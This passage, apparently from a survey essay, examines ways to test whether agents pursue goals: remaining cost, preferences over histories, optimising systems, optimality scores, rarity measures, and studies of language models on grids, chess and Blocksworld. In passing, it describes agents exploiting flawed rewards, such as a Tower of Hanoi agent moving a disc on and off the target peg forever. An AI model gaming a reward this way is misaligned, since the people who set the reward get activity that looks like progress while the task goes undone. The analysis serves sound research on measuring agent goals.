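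Having to name the goal first is less of a drawback when there are several candidates to compare. Suppose the observer tests the seven-move solution against the goal of getting all the discs to the *spare* peg. That goal is seven moves away at the start and after every move of the solution. No move is good, and persistence for this candidate is −5/9, well below chance. An observer who counted discs and stopped watching after three moves would probably name the wrong goal, because two discs are then on the spare peg and none are on the target peg.

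Remaining cost does not help an observer test for a goal that cannot be reached. Constructing a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass, is impossible, so someone who tries is infinitely far from success in every state and no move reduces the remaining cost. The observer can instead calculate the remaining cost in the world as the agent believes it to be, much as Arghal and colleagues scored a language model's moves against the grid they had decoded from its internal activity. But this requires knowing the agent's beliefs as well as its candidate goal.

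### Preferences over whole histories

A more radical replacement drops final states altogether. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) define a goal as a preference over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They use distributions because the same policy can produce a different history each time. Given any two distributions, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

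Amir and his co-authors group all the distributions between which the agent is indifferent and call each group a telic state, after the Greek word for an end. If someone only wants to reach the park, all routes there belong to one group, but if they also want coffee, the routes that pass the café form a separate group. The goal determines which differences between histories matter, and the observer does not need to supply a distance or a final state.

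The usual kind of reward, a Markov reward, cannot express every such goal because it depends only on the current situation and not on how the agent got there. Abel and Ho report a theorem that some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones match no Markov reward. For example, suppose an agent passes two junctions in turn and its goal is to turn the same way at both. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for left and right at the first junction, and L₂ and R₂ those at the second. To express the goal, L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂ would each have to be larger than both L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. This is impossible because the two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones.

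The problem disappears if the state at the second junction includes a record of the first turn, because the reward can then depend on both turns. But this makes the state space larger, and every further yes-or-no fact the agent has to remember can double it. Abel and Ho also list more expressive ways of stating goals, including temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always" and "eventually".

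Amir and his co-authors tried out their framework on rats. In each trial, a rat sniffed an odour and then poked its nose into a well on the left or right to get sugar water. Two of the odours indicated which well would pay out, and a third left the choice open. For a block of trials at a time, one well gave more liquid than the other or gave it sooner, and the rats had to find out which. The researchers considered goals of the form

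g(h) = β₁(big − small) + β₂(short − long) + β₃(right − left),

where each bracket is a difference between two counts in the history h: large and small amounts, short and long delays, and pokes to the right and left. Dividing g by the number of trials gives what they call the goal alignment coefficient. For each rat, they found the weights that made this coefficient as high as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.

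Such a fit finds the weights that make an animal look most goal-directed, even if it has no goal. The researchers therefore repeated the fit for simulated animals that were given the same odours but chose wells at random. The weights on amount and delay were significantly larger for the real rats, but the weight on side was not. The real rats' coefficients were also higher with the fitted weights, but not with random weights.

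This is good evidence that the rats' choices favoured larger and earlier rewards, but weaker evidence that the rats pursued those rewards as goals, because the coefficient rises with any consistent tendency. A broken machine that always poked to the right would score at least 1, with nearly all the weight on side. The researchers also chose the three counts themselves, and counts ignore order, which matters for a goal such as getting coffee before going to the park. In a supplement, they extend the framework to goals that depend on which action follows which observation.

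Amir and colleagues also define a distance from a policy to a telic state. For each distribution of histories in the telic state, they calculate its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution that the policy produces, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and they take the smallest value, D. Over N histories, the probability that the policy happens to produce a sample typical of the telic state shrinks roughly as e^(−ND). For example, suppose someone passes the café on a random quarter of all walks, and the goal is to pass it on half of them. Then

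D = ½ ln(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ ln(½ ÷ ¾) ≈ 0.144,

and the probability of meeting the goal by luck falls by about 13 per cent with each additional walk. This distance describes how much a policy would have to change. It does not show whether an agent is making progress within a single walk, so it complements remaining cost and cannot replace it.

### Bodies and arrays of numbers

Researchers have also applied the idea of movement towards a goal to spaces other than physical space. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) defines a space as a collection of states with some notion of similarity or distance between them. The states can be anatomical shapes or patterns of gene activity, so persistence and plasticity apply to a developing body as they do to a falcon.

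When experimenters scrambled the facial organs of tadpoles, most of the face still ended up in the right arrangement as the animals became frogs. The eyes and jaws took paths that they never take in normal development, and some overshot their positions and came back. Newt kidney tubules are another example. Several cells normally form the wall of the tubule. When experimenters made the cells much larger, fewer cells formed the wall, and when the cells were very large, a single one wrapped around itself to produce a tubule of the same diameter. In both cases a fixed sequence of movements would have produced the wrong shape, so the experiments are fairly strong evidence that the process is organised around the result.

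A third example is less clear. Barium blocks the potassium channels of planarian flatworms and makes their heads degenerate. The remaining tails then grow new heads that tolerate barium and differ from normal heads in only a handful of gene transcripts. Fields and Levin describe this response as a search through the possible combinations of gene activity. They argue that the worms do not meet barium in the wild and have no time to try every combination. Nobody knows how the worms do it. Fields and Levin suggest that the cells may register only a change in membrane voltage, for which they already have a response. If so, the worms may be doing very little searching.

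In all three examples the body reaches or restores some condition, so they address the lack of a given distance but not goals about a whole history. Fields and Levin say that observers choose the space, and that several choices may be equally useful. They sensibly treat statements about goals as "engineering claims", to be judged by the prediction and control they allow. Their more general theory, in which systems act to reduce errors in predicting their surroundings, is less useful for testing, because they apply it to all physical systems that last long enough to observe.

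Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, applied the approach to a much simpler system, an array of 100 numbers. A central program normally sorts such an array, but in their version each number, which they call a cell, follows its own local rule. Under the rule based on bubble sort, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller. The researchers also froze up to three cells. A frozen cell never started a swap, and in some runs the other cells could not move it either.

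Several arrays still sorted well despite this damage. With one frozen cell that other cells could move, the bubble-sort arrays averaged 0 final errors over 100 runs, and with three they averaged 2.64. When the other cells could not move the frozen ones, the averages rose to 1.91 with one frozen cell and 5.37 with three.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for what they call delayed gratification, in which a temporary drop in sortedness, the percentage of cells that follow the right order, leads to later gains. A random walker would also have such setbacks, so they checked whether the effect increased with the number of frozen cells, which act as obstacles. For the bubble-sort rule, their index of delayed gratification rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. For the insertion-sort rule, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. The selection-sort rule showed no clear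 trend. They conclude that the first two methods backtrack in response to obstacles.

That conclusion depends on the measure. In the array 2, 4, 1, 3, both rules allow the 1 to swap with the 4, which produces 2, 1, 4, 3. The number of neighbouring pairs in the wrong order rises from one to two, so the array looks less sorted. But the fewest swaps between neighbours needed to sort it fall from three to two. Every swap under these two rules corrects one wrongly ordered pair and leaves the order of all other pairs unchanged. If we count all wrongly ordered pairs, adjacent or not, the arrays never backtrack, with or without frozen cells. The setbacks seem to come from the choice of measure, like those of the Hanoi solver under disc counting.

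The same study contains a counterexample to end-state tests. The researchers mixed cells that sorted upwards with cells that sorted downwards, and the arrays settled at an average sortedness of 42.5, 73.73 or 38.31 per cent, depending on which rules they had combined. An end-state test would make 42.5 per cent sortedness the goal of the first mixture, although half the cells were following a rule for complete ascending order and half a rule for complete descending order.

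### Optimising systems

Flint's definition still relies on end states, but it allows a set of them instead of just one. An optimising system tends to evolve from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller set of target configurations, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes both the agent and whatever it acts on. For example, builders and their materials in a sealed chamber form an optimising system if the finished house matches the blueprint even when someone removes a few walls during construction.

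A target set can represent checkmate, and also the full size of a tree, which the tree can reach with many different arrangements of branches. The definition does not need a measure of distance. It excludes a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push. It also excludes a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle but does not return a molecule placed outside, so there is no larger basin from which the water moves to a smaller target set.

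The target need not be a physical arrangement. One of Flint's examples is a program that looks for the square root of two by adjusting a guess, x, in small steps that reduce (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess mid-run, later steps correct the change. Flint counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin, which is too generous. With Flint's step size, a guess of 30 makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, and the numbers grow without limit. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, which makes (x² − 2)² just as small as the positive root does. That result is a success if the goal is to minimise (x² − 2)² and a failure if the goal is to find the positive root. An observer who tried only positive guesses near 1 could not tell which goal the program had.

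The definition is still an end-state criterion, though a flexible one. It covers keeping a promise only if the configuration contains a trace of what happened. Flint still calls the person making money, together with the surrounding economy, an optimising system, but replaces the target set with a gradient of ever higher balances. The definition also doesn't specify how much smaller the target set must be than the basin. Flint excludes the universe as a whole, or at most calls it an extremely weak case, because nearly all its possible configurations are already close to the maximum disorder it is moving towards.

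### Choosing the space after the fact

If observers may choose the space, the distance and the target, they might be able to make anything look goal-directed. *Defining optimization* raises the objection that, whatever a system ends up doing, someone can call that exact outcome its goal. Requiring a distance measure does not by itself prevent this. An observer can film billiard balls until they stop, then define each arrangement's distance from the final one as the number of seconds the balls took to get there. By that measure, the balls make steady progress towards the final arrangement.

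Zhang and colleagues come close to doing this. When they mixed two sorting rules in an array with many repeated values, cells with the same rule tended to end up side by side. In two of the mixtures, the average share of cells with such neighbours ended at 0.65 and 0.7. They describe this as behaviour that can "aim for a specific parameter value". But they also found a simpler explanation that fits these mixtures, because cells with the more efficient rule reach their places first. To show that the array aims for 0.7, they would have to push the value up and down and see whether it returned.

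The billiard balls fail that kind of test. If someone moves one ball during a second run, the balls stop in a different arrangement, and the goal inferred from the first run predicts the wrong result. The observer can invent a new goal for the second run, and another for the third. The objection therefore holds if the observer chooses the goal after seeing the behaviour it is meant to explain. It is much weaker if the observer first fixes the space, the target and the measure of progress, and then tries new starting points and disturbances. Remaining cost leaves the observer even less choice, because the rules and the target peg determine every number in the last column of the Hanoi table.

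Some of the remaining freedom is harmless. Abel and Ho distinguish a goal's written form from its content, which they take to be a ranking of policies. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not how the policies rank. Similarly, the goals of eating out less and cooking at home more may lead to much the same behaviour. Two observers who use different numbers really disagree only if their numbers rank policies differently.

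This suggests checking any proposed measure of progress by working out what behaviour would score best on it. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, tries to improve on the previous day's time. If improvements count and setbacks do not, the best strategy is to get slower and faster again, over and over. The remedy, from a 1999 result on reward functions, is to subtract as much for each setback as the corresponding improvement adds. In the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, if an agent receives a reward of 1 for each disc it places on the target peg and no penalty for removing one, it does best by moving the small disc on and off forever. If each removal carries a penalty of 1, the total always equals the number of discs on the peg, so the agent reaches the maximum of 3 only by solving the puzzle.

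None of this excludes very simple systems. A program that resets a variable to zero at every step always returns to its target, and adding variables to reset can make its basin arbitrarily large. A ball in a valley also meets Flint's definition. Flint accepts this and grades such systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can overcome. A barrier could stop the ball, but a capable robot tasked with getting it to the bottom would lift it over. Flint also points out that a tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point just as reliably, while no comparably small change would redirect a ball rolling by itself. This clearly distinguishes the two systems, but testing for it means altering the robot's memory as well as watching what the robot does.

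## Comparing an agent's moves with the best possible moves

An observer who can calculate the distance to a goal from every state also knows the best action in each state, and can check how often an agent takes it. The observer chooses a candidate goal, computes an optimal policy for it, records the agent's trajectories and measures how far they fall short of that policy. For a small maze, a standard search algorithm finds the optimal policy exactly. For chess, researchers use Stockfish, which plays far better than any human but gives only approximate evaluations.

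### Five ways to score the gap

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the primary measure for language-model agents is the success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent achieves the specified goal. The guide also defines efficiency as L*/L, where L* is the length of the shortest successful trajectory and L is the length of the agent's trajectory. A failed attempt has an efficiency of 0. Some researchers instead report the extra length as a fraction of the shortest length, (L − L*)/L*.

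The share of optimal actions is the number of steps at which the agent picked a best action, divided by the number of all its steps. Lost return is the reward that an optimal policy would collect minus the reward that the agent collects. The last score, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares probabilities in a single state:

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q).

Here p and q are the probabilities that the agent and the optimal policy give to each action, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the score ranges from 0, when p and q are identical, to 1, when the agent and the optimal policy never choose the same action.

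Three agents in the nine-cell room show how these scores differ. Each starts in the bottom-left cell, with the object in the top right. The direct agent goes up, up, right, right. The hesitant agent goes up and back down before taking the same route. The pacing agent steps up and down until the cut-off at 200 moves.

| | Direct | Hesitant | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the object | yes | yes | no |
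| Efficiency | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Share of optimal actions | 1 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| Lost return | 0 | 0.2 | 20.7 |
| Divergence, averaged over cells visited | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The direct agent, the hesitant one, and an agent that happens to find the object after 150 random moves all have the same success rate. Their efficiency scores differ, but efficiency is 0 for every failure, whether the agent stopped one step short or never moved. If researchers average efficiency over successful attempts only, they leave out the tasks the agent found hardest.

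Half of the pacing agent's moves are optimal, but it makes no overall progress. The share of optimal actions also counts all mistakes equally, so a chess player who makes 39 excellent moves and then gives away the queen scores 97.5 per cent and probably loses. Lost return reflects the size of a mistake, but on a scale the observer chose. With a cut-off at 50 moves, the pacing agent's lost return would be 5.7 instead of 20.7 for the same behaviour.

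Divergence penalises harmless habits. The direct agent never makes a mistake, but it scores worse for always going up first, because the optimal policy is usually defined to choose evenly between equally good moves. Measuring divergence also requires many visits to each state, because after a single visit any agent appears to pick one action with certainty.

### Every policy is optimal for something

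All five scores depend on the candidate goal, and an observer who can choose the goal after watching the agent can always find one that gives a perfect score. If the reward is the same constant at every step and all attempts last equally long, every policy is optimal. Excluding constant rewards doesn't help, because the observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The agent's policy is then the only optimal one, even if the agent is malfunctioning. The claim that an agent is optimal for some reward function is therefore uninformative unless the observer restricts the reward functions or shows that few policies would do as well.

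If we restrict which rewards are allowed, some policies are not optimal for any of them. Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, A or B, and at each step either stays or changes rooms. There are four policies: settle in A, settle in B, always stay put, and always change rooms. If rewards may depend only on which room the agent is in, and the two rooms have different rewards, the best policy is to settle in the room with the higher reward. Always staying and always changing are not optimal for any such reward.

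But the restriction also excludes some real goals. Someone who paces between two rooms for exercise cares about moving, not about which room they are in. If the observer includes such goals by allowing rewards for particular moves, always changing rooms is again optimal for some rewards, and so is always staying. Behaviour alone cannot settle which goals are worth considering, so the observer has to decide.

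### How rare success is

The other remedy is to ask how surprising the agent's success would be if nothing were aiming at the goal. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of this kind, optimisation power, in *Measuring Optimization Power*. It takes all outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, finds their share of all possible outcomes, and converts this to bits:

optimisation power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least this good).

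The three-disc Tower of Hanoi has 27 arrangements and one is the solution, so solving it scores log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. Ending in the second-best arrangement would score one bit less.

Counting outcomes equally can overstate how much an agent optimises. A mouse that falls into the black hole in a nine-cell grid would score log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, even though, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, it ends up there whatever it does. Yudkowsky avoids this by letting the observer weight outcomes by their probability without optimisation. The hole then has probability 1, and falling into it scores 0 bits. In practice, the observer has to estimate these probabilities, usually inexactly.

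An observer who picks the target after seeing thirty coin flips could still credit them with 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers that stating the supposed goal must shorten the description of what happens by more than the statement's own length. He adds that we don't need a goal to describe a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands heads" is a complete description.

A commenter on the essay raised a further problem. Suppose any optimiser that could be at work would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result is then evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts. The commenter is right, and the problem applies to every measure of rarity. A result that is unlikely under chance is evidence for a goal only to the extent that pursuing the goal makes the result more likely.

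Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, compares complexity instead of counting outcomes. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write Kosoy's measure for a policy π as

g(π) = maxᵤ,ₘ [min K(π′) − K(u, M)],

where u is a utility function, M fixes the assumptions about the surroundings, and K is the length of the shortest description. The minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π by u. A policy scores highly if a short goal explains it and no short policy does equally well. The trick of rewarding whatever the agent does fails here, because the description of such a reward is about as long as the description of the policy itself.

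However, "try every policy and keep the best one for u" is itself a short description of an optimal policy, so the difference stays small wherever a computer can carry out that search. Counting computing time as well as length can avoid this. Even then, nobody can calculate the maximum over all utility functions for a realistic system, so the measure is more useful for explaining why contrived goals don't count than for testing an agent.

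Rarity measures give low scores for easy goals, even to an agent that pursues them perfectly. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) reports an experiment in which the goal region of a grid grew from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. As the region grew, optimal policies gave less evidence for the true goal. The evidence for the best-fitting candidate goal stayed higher than that, because the agent went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to want only those. An observer who looks for the strongest evidence of a goal may therefore settle on one that is too narrow.

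### Near-optimality for sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera combine restriction and rarity. They draw policies in three ways: uniformly at random, by finding a near-optimal policy for a random reward function, and by doing the same for a sparse reward function, which assigns noticeable reward to only a few states or transitions. They then define goal-directedness as a ratio, such as

G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random policies).

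In the two rooms, with a random reward for each room, settling in A is optimal half the time, while a random draw picks it a quarter of the time, so its G is 2. Settling in B also scores 2, and always staying and always changing both score 0. The scores depend on whether rewards attach to rooms or to moves. If each of the four possible moves has its own random reward and the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, settling in either room scores about 1.42 and always changing scores about 1.17. Always staying also scores 0 here.

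Xu and Rivera use sparse rewards as a stand-in for simple goals, since a reward on a few states takes less to specify than a reward on all of them. They also expect sparse rewards to favour policies that look far ahead. They accept near-optimal policies because no real agent is exactly optimal for anything complicated.

The probabilities in G are too hard to calculate in larger worlds, so a classifier is trained to predict which of the two ways a policy was drawn. If both ways are equally common and the classifier gives probability c to the one in the numerator, G is c/(1 − c).

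They first tried this on 10,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions, in which the agent could always stay where it was. They solved half of the worlds and gave the other half random policies. The best clue was whether a policy stayed in one state indefinitely, and the second best was how many other states were directly reachable from those it visited. Random policies stayed put more often, much like the policy of always staying in the two rooms. Combining clues raised accuracy by only about one to four percentage points. Using these clues, the classifiers could not adequately separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense rewards.

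A harder test used Taxi, a standard simulated task with 500 states in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on random dense rewards and 50 on random sparse ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. They then altered other policies to see what the classifiers were detecting. Changing 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops left the ratings about the same. Swapping the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north where it had driven south and east where it had driven west, didn't change the ratings either.

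This is strong evidence that the classifiers were not measuring goal-directedness. The swaps did not change how often the taxi stayed in place, and Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers probably relied on a feature like this. They describe these tests as inconclusive overall, partly because there is no agreed set of goal-directed policies to check against.

They also fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems, correcting it either on every token (a word or piece of a word) or on only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier given the model's internal activity could usually tell these versions apart, even on a second collection of problems. This is weak evidence about goals, because the error on a randomly chosen token is on average the same as the error over all tokens. The versions corrected on fewer tokens therefore had much the same objective, with a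 noisier training signal.

### Good moves from memory, bad moves from a pursuer

If someone wrote the best move for each cell of the nine-cell room on a card, a machine that only looked up moves on the card would get a perfect score. A rarity measure of its moves would not distinguish it from a machine that worked out its route. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay argued about a version of this. One concluded that playing draughts takes no optimisation power, because a program can now play it without error. Another replied that producing the known solution still took optimisation. Both are partly right, because somebody or something had to optimise to produce the card, but it may not have been the machine that reads it.

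The difference matters for prediction once the agent faces situations that the card doesn't cover. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) compared language models' moves in three kinds of position, with 500 positions of each kind. Familiar positions had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers produced less familiar ones by playing ten random legal moves for each side from the start and keeping only positions missing from the database. They produced the strangest by placing pieces on the board at random. They used Stockfish to measure how much value each move lost, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and capped the loss at 1,000 per move.

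GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did well in familiar positions. Its legal moves lost 26 centipawns on average, about a quarter of what random legal moves lost. On scattered boards its legal moves were no better than random ones, and at least 70 per cent of its answers were illegal. More reasoning helped a great deal, but the model still lost 299 centipawns on scattered boards, compared with 12 in familiar positions. Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, gave illegal moves 0.2 per cent of the time in familiar positions and 52 per cent of the time on scattered boards.

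Scattered boards may be harder, so the lost value alone doesn't prove that the models were remembering openings. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program, also lost more there, 54 centipawns compared with 4. The illegal moves are better evidence, since the rules are the same on every board and Leela never broke them. The scoring also affects the comparison with random play, because Pleiss and colleagues counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns, while their random player chose only among legal moves. By that score, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did worse than the random player everywhere except in familiar positions.

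Bad moves are just as ambiguous. *SokoBench* (2026) tested reasoning models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The models often repeated the same moves or reasoning steps without detecting the repetition, and most of their errors came from miscounting. A model that miscounts the squares to a box may still be trying to solve the puzzle. To address this, researchers can test the agent's abilities separately and adjust the score, or look inside the model for the map it may be using.

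### A language model on grids

Arghal and colleagues compared an agent's moves with those of an optimal policy, then examined the agent's internal activity. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025. At each step, it received the whole grid as text, with instructions to reach the goal square in as few moves as possible, and chose one move.

Each grid had sides of 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares and one of six wall densities, from an open room (0) to a maze without circular paths (1). For each combination, the researchers generated ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each, for a total of 3,000 runs. They stopped a run when it reached one and a half times the length of the shortest path. They used the model's low reasoning setting because, with more reasoning allowed, its reasoning did not finish on large, dense grids.

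| Grids | Moves optimal on the real grid (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes on the real grid that were optimal on the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| Side 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| Side 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| Side 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| Side 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Density 0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | no mistakes |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
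| Density 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| Density 1 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

Accuracy on the real grid fell steadily as size and density increased. It also fell with distance from the goal, but once the researchers controlled for size and density, distance mattered only on the larger grids. Divergence from the optimal policy rose under the same conditions. One would expect this pattern from an agent that heads for the goal with limited ability, but also from one that follows a rough rule that works best in open rooms.

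Part of the decline occurs because random choices are right less often in mazes. In a maze without circular paths, exactly one of the four directions is right, so random choices would be right 25 per cent of the time. In an open room, they would be right more often, because two directions are right unless the agent is already in line with the goal. Lee and McShea's correction for chance turns the agent's 66.6 per cent in the mazes into 0.55, so its choices were far from random even where it did worst.

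Arghal and colleagues then reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes the difficulty. Across 300 pairs of grids, none of these changes made a significant difference to any score. For success and accuracy, the p-values ranged from 0.18 to 0.95 and the effects were small. This counts against the idea that the agent favoured one side of the grid or did well only because of where the goal was. The agent may still have behaved differently on the two versions of a grid, because an average can stay the same while individual moves change.

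In grids where a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of these runs, so an observer who looked only at success would have seen little sign of this behaviour.

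The 75 per cent figure needs a baseline, because even random mistakes often lead towards a given object. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of games in its training data. The instructions could be a simpler explanation. They were the same for all the key grids and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. A model that applied this advice too widely would fetch a useless key even if it had not learned to favour keys in training. Removing the advice would help to separate the two explanations.

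In another layout, two routes to the goal were equally short and one passed the key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The share of optimal actions cannot show this preference, because both routes are optimal. The agent succeeded in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, but with at most 100 pairs of runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

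### What the model's internal activity added

Arghal and colleagues used classifiers called probes to decode the agent's representation of the grid from the model's activity at the short markers between the instructions and the reply. The probes classified each position as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A probe with one hidden layer was right for about 70 per cent of positions, while a simpler linear probe never exceeded 40 per cent.

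The maps were blurry because the probe, which rarely missed the goal, also labelled many neighbouring squares as the goal. Arghal and colleagues found that only 7 per cent of these labels were correct on the largest grids. The single most likely square was the true goal in 80 per cent of cases on the smallest grids and 20 per cent on the largest, although the average error stayed below two squares.

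The last column of the table breaks down the 58 per cent of mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map. This figure calls for caution because some of the matches could be due to chance. The share is highest at low wall densities, where about half of all moves may be optimal on any map. In the mazes it is 37.4 per cent, and an unrelated map would match between a quarter and a third of such mistakes by chance.

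Overall, 86.9 per cent of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid, compared with 82.5 per cent on the decoded maps. Of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent were optimal on the real grid, depending on its size. The probe may therefore be decoding the map less accurately than the model represents it. To allow for this, the researchers counted a move as optimal if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then explained more moves than the real grid did, but accepting more positions also makes more moves count as optimal. Mistaken maps probably explain some of the failures, but the data don't establish how many.

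Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66 per cent of the time using the model's activity after reasoning, compared with 42 per cent using the activity before. The activity before reasoning was better for predicting all of the first five moves correctly, with a success rate of 7.3 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The true baseline is probably higher, because straight stretches make some sequences easy to guess. The accuracy of the maps fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning, which suggests that the model's activity then encoded less about the layout and more about the next move.

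To test whether this information affects the agent's moves, the researchers replaced the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. Replacing it at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing it at all layers changed the move, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. A probe can find information that the model contains but doesn't use at that point. The evidence is thus weaker than in Mini and colleagues' maze network, where changing a few channels that tracked the cheese often redirected the mouse.

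### Stronger models and other tasks

These results concern one small model on one spatial task, with the whole grid in view and little reasoning. They may not hold even on a slightly different grid. When Arghal and colleagues hid the squares the agent had not yet come near, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly and walked into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but also backtracked and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its reasoning was mostly about its current position and rarely mentioned earlier moves. The researchers left this version for later work because they could not tell whether the models lacked ability or were not pursuing the goal.

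In chess, the goal is to win rather than to reach a place. *Game Arena* (2026) had ten leading models from five laboratories, as of February 2026, play one another and used Stockfish to estimate each side's chance of winning throughout the game. Gemini 3 Pro's advantage over almost every opponent grew as the game went on. Weaker models made more illegal moves towards the end, when positions are less familiar, which fits Pleiss and colleagues' findings. Stockfish's estimates show when a player falls behind, but a player can lose ground to a better opponent while still trying to win.

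Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro much longer problems in Blocksworld, where a planner rearranges towers of blocks one block at a time. They set the problems so that a formula gives the length of the best plan:

C = Σ 2 × (blocks on top of each target block) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1).

If the task is to put one block on another, the best plan takes two steps for each block on top of either one and two for the final move. With seven blocks on the first and three on the second, that is 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 steps. This formula works even for problems so large that a search program guaranteed to find optimal plans ran out of time on all of them.

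When each tower contained at most one target block, the model produced optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. To check that it was not relying on familiar facts about blocks, the researchers rewrote the problems as abstract rules for attaching and detaching points in a network. The model still found optimal plans, although it began to fail at around 90 target blocks. It is therefore unlikely to have succeeded by remembering solutions to standard Blocksworld problems.

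In Bohnet and colleagues' series that increased the number of target blocks, about 58 per cent of the model's plans worked, but it solved only 21 per cent of problems optimally. Many working plans were therefore longer than necessary, though perhaps most were only slightly longer. These totals don't quite fit the paper's description of the model as either finding an optimal plan or failing completely.

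When the researchers placed two target blocks in each tower, the success rate stayed at about 58 per cent, but the model found an optimal solution to only 10 per cent of problems. Its working plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. With one target block per tower, the simple rule of clearing each target block in turn and then stacking it is optimal. The same rule can waste moves when target blocks share a tower. An observer who had seen only the simpler problems might have concluded that the model was minimising the number of moves, when it may have been following a rule that happens to minimise them in those problems.

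## Testing whether an assumed goal predicts behaviour

Some tests measure how well an assumed goal predicts an agent's behaviour, whether or not the behaviour is any good. An observer who compares the agent with an optimal policy would treat every mistake as evidence against the goal, but anyone who pursues a goal makes mistakes, and some are predictable. A beginner at chess who wants to win, for example, will usually take an undefended queen and will often walk into a trap. An observer who assumes that the beginner wants to win can predict many of these moves, though few are the best available.

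### The intentional stance

The best-known form of this idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. One can trace the electrical events inside the machine (the physical stance), follow its program (the design stance), or assume that it has certain goals and information and work out the most reasonable move (the intentional stance). Dennett thought that the best programs of the time were already too complex for even their designers to predict by the first two methods. The intentional stance also works for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. Without knowing anything about the mouse's brain or training, we expect it to go to the cheese.

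Assuming a goal rarely lets us predict a single action. Dennett (1981) writes in *True Believers* that a typical chess position has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them. If there are thirty legal moves, a random player would choose one of those six only a fifth of the time, so if an opponent nearly always chooses one, that is good evidence that the opponent wants to win.

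A prediction can also come true without supporting the assumed goal it was based on. Dennett imagines someone who says that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay put, but we already knew that it would, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit. Correct predictions support an assumed goal only if we couldn't have made them just as easily without it.

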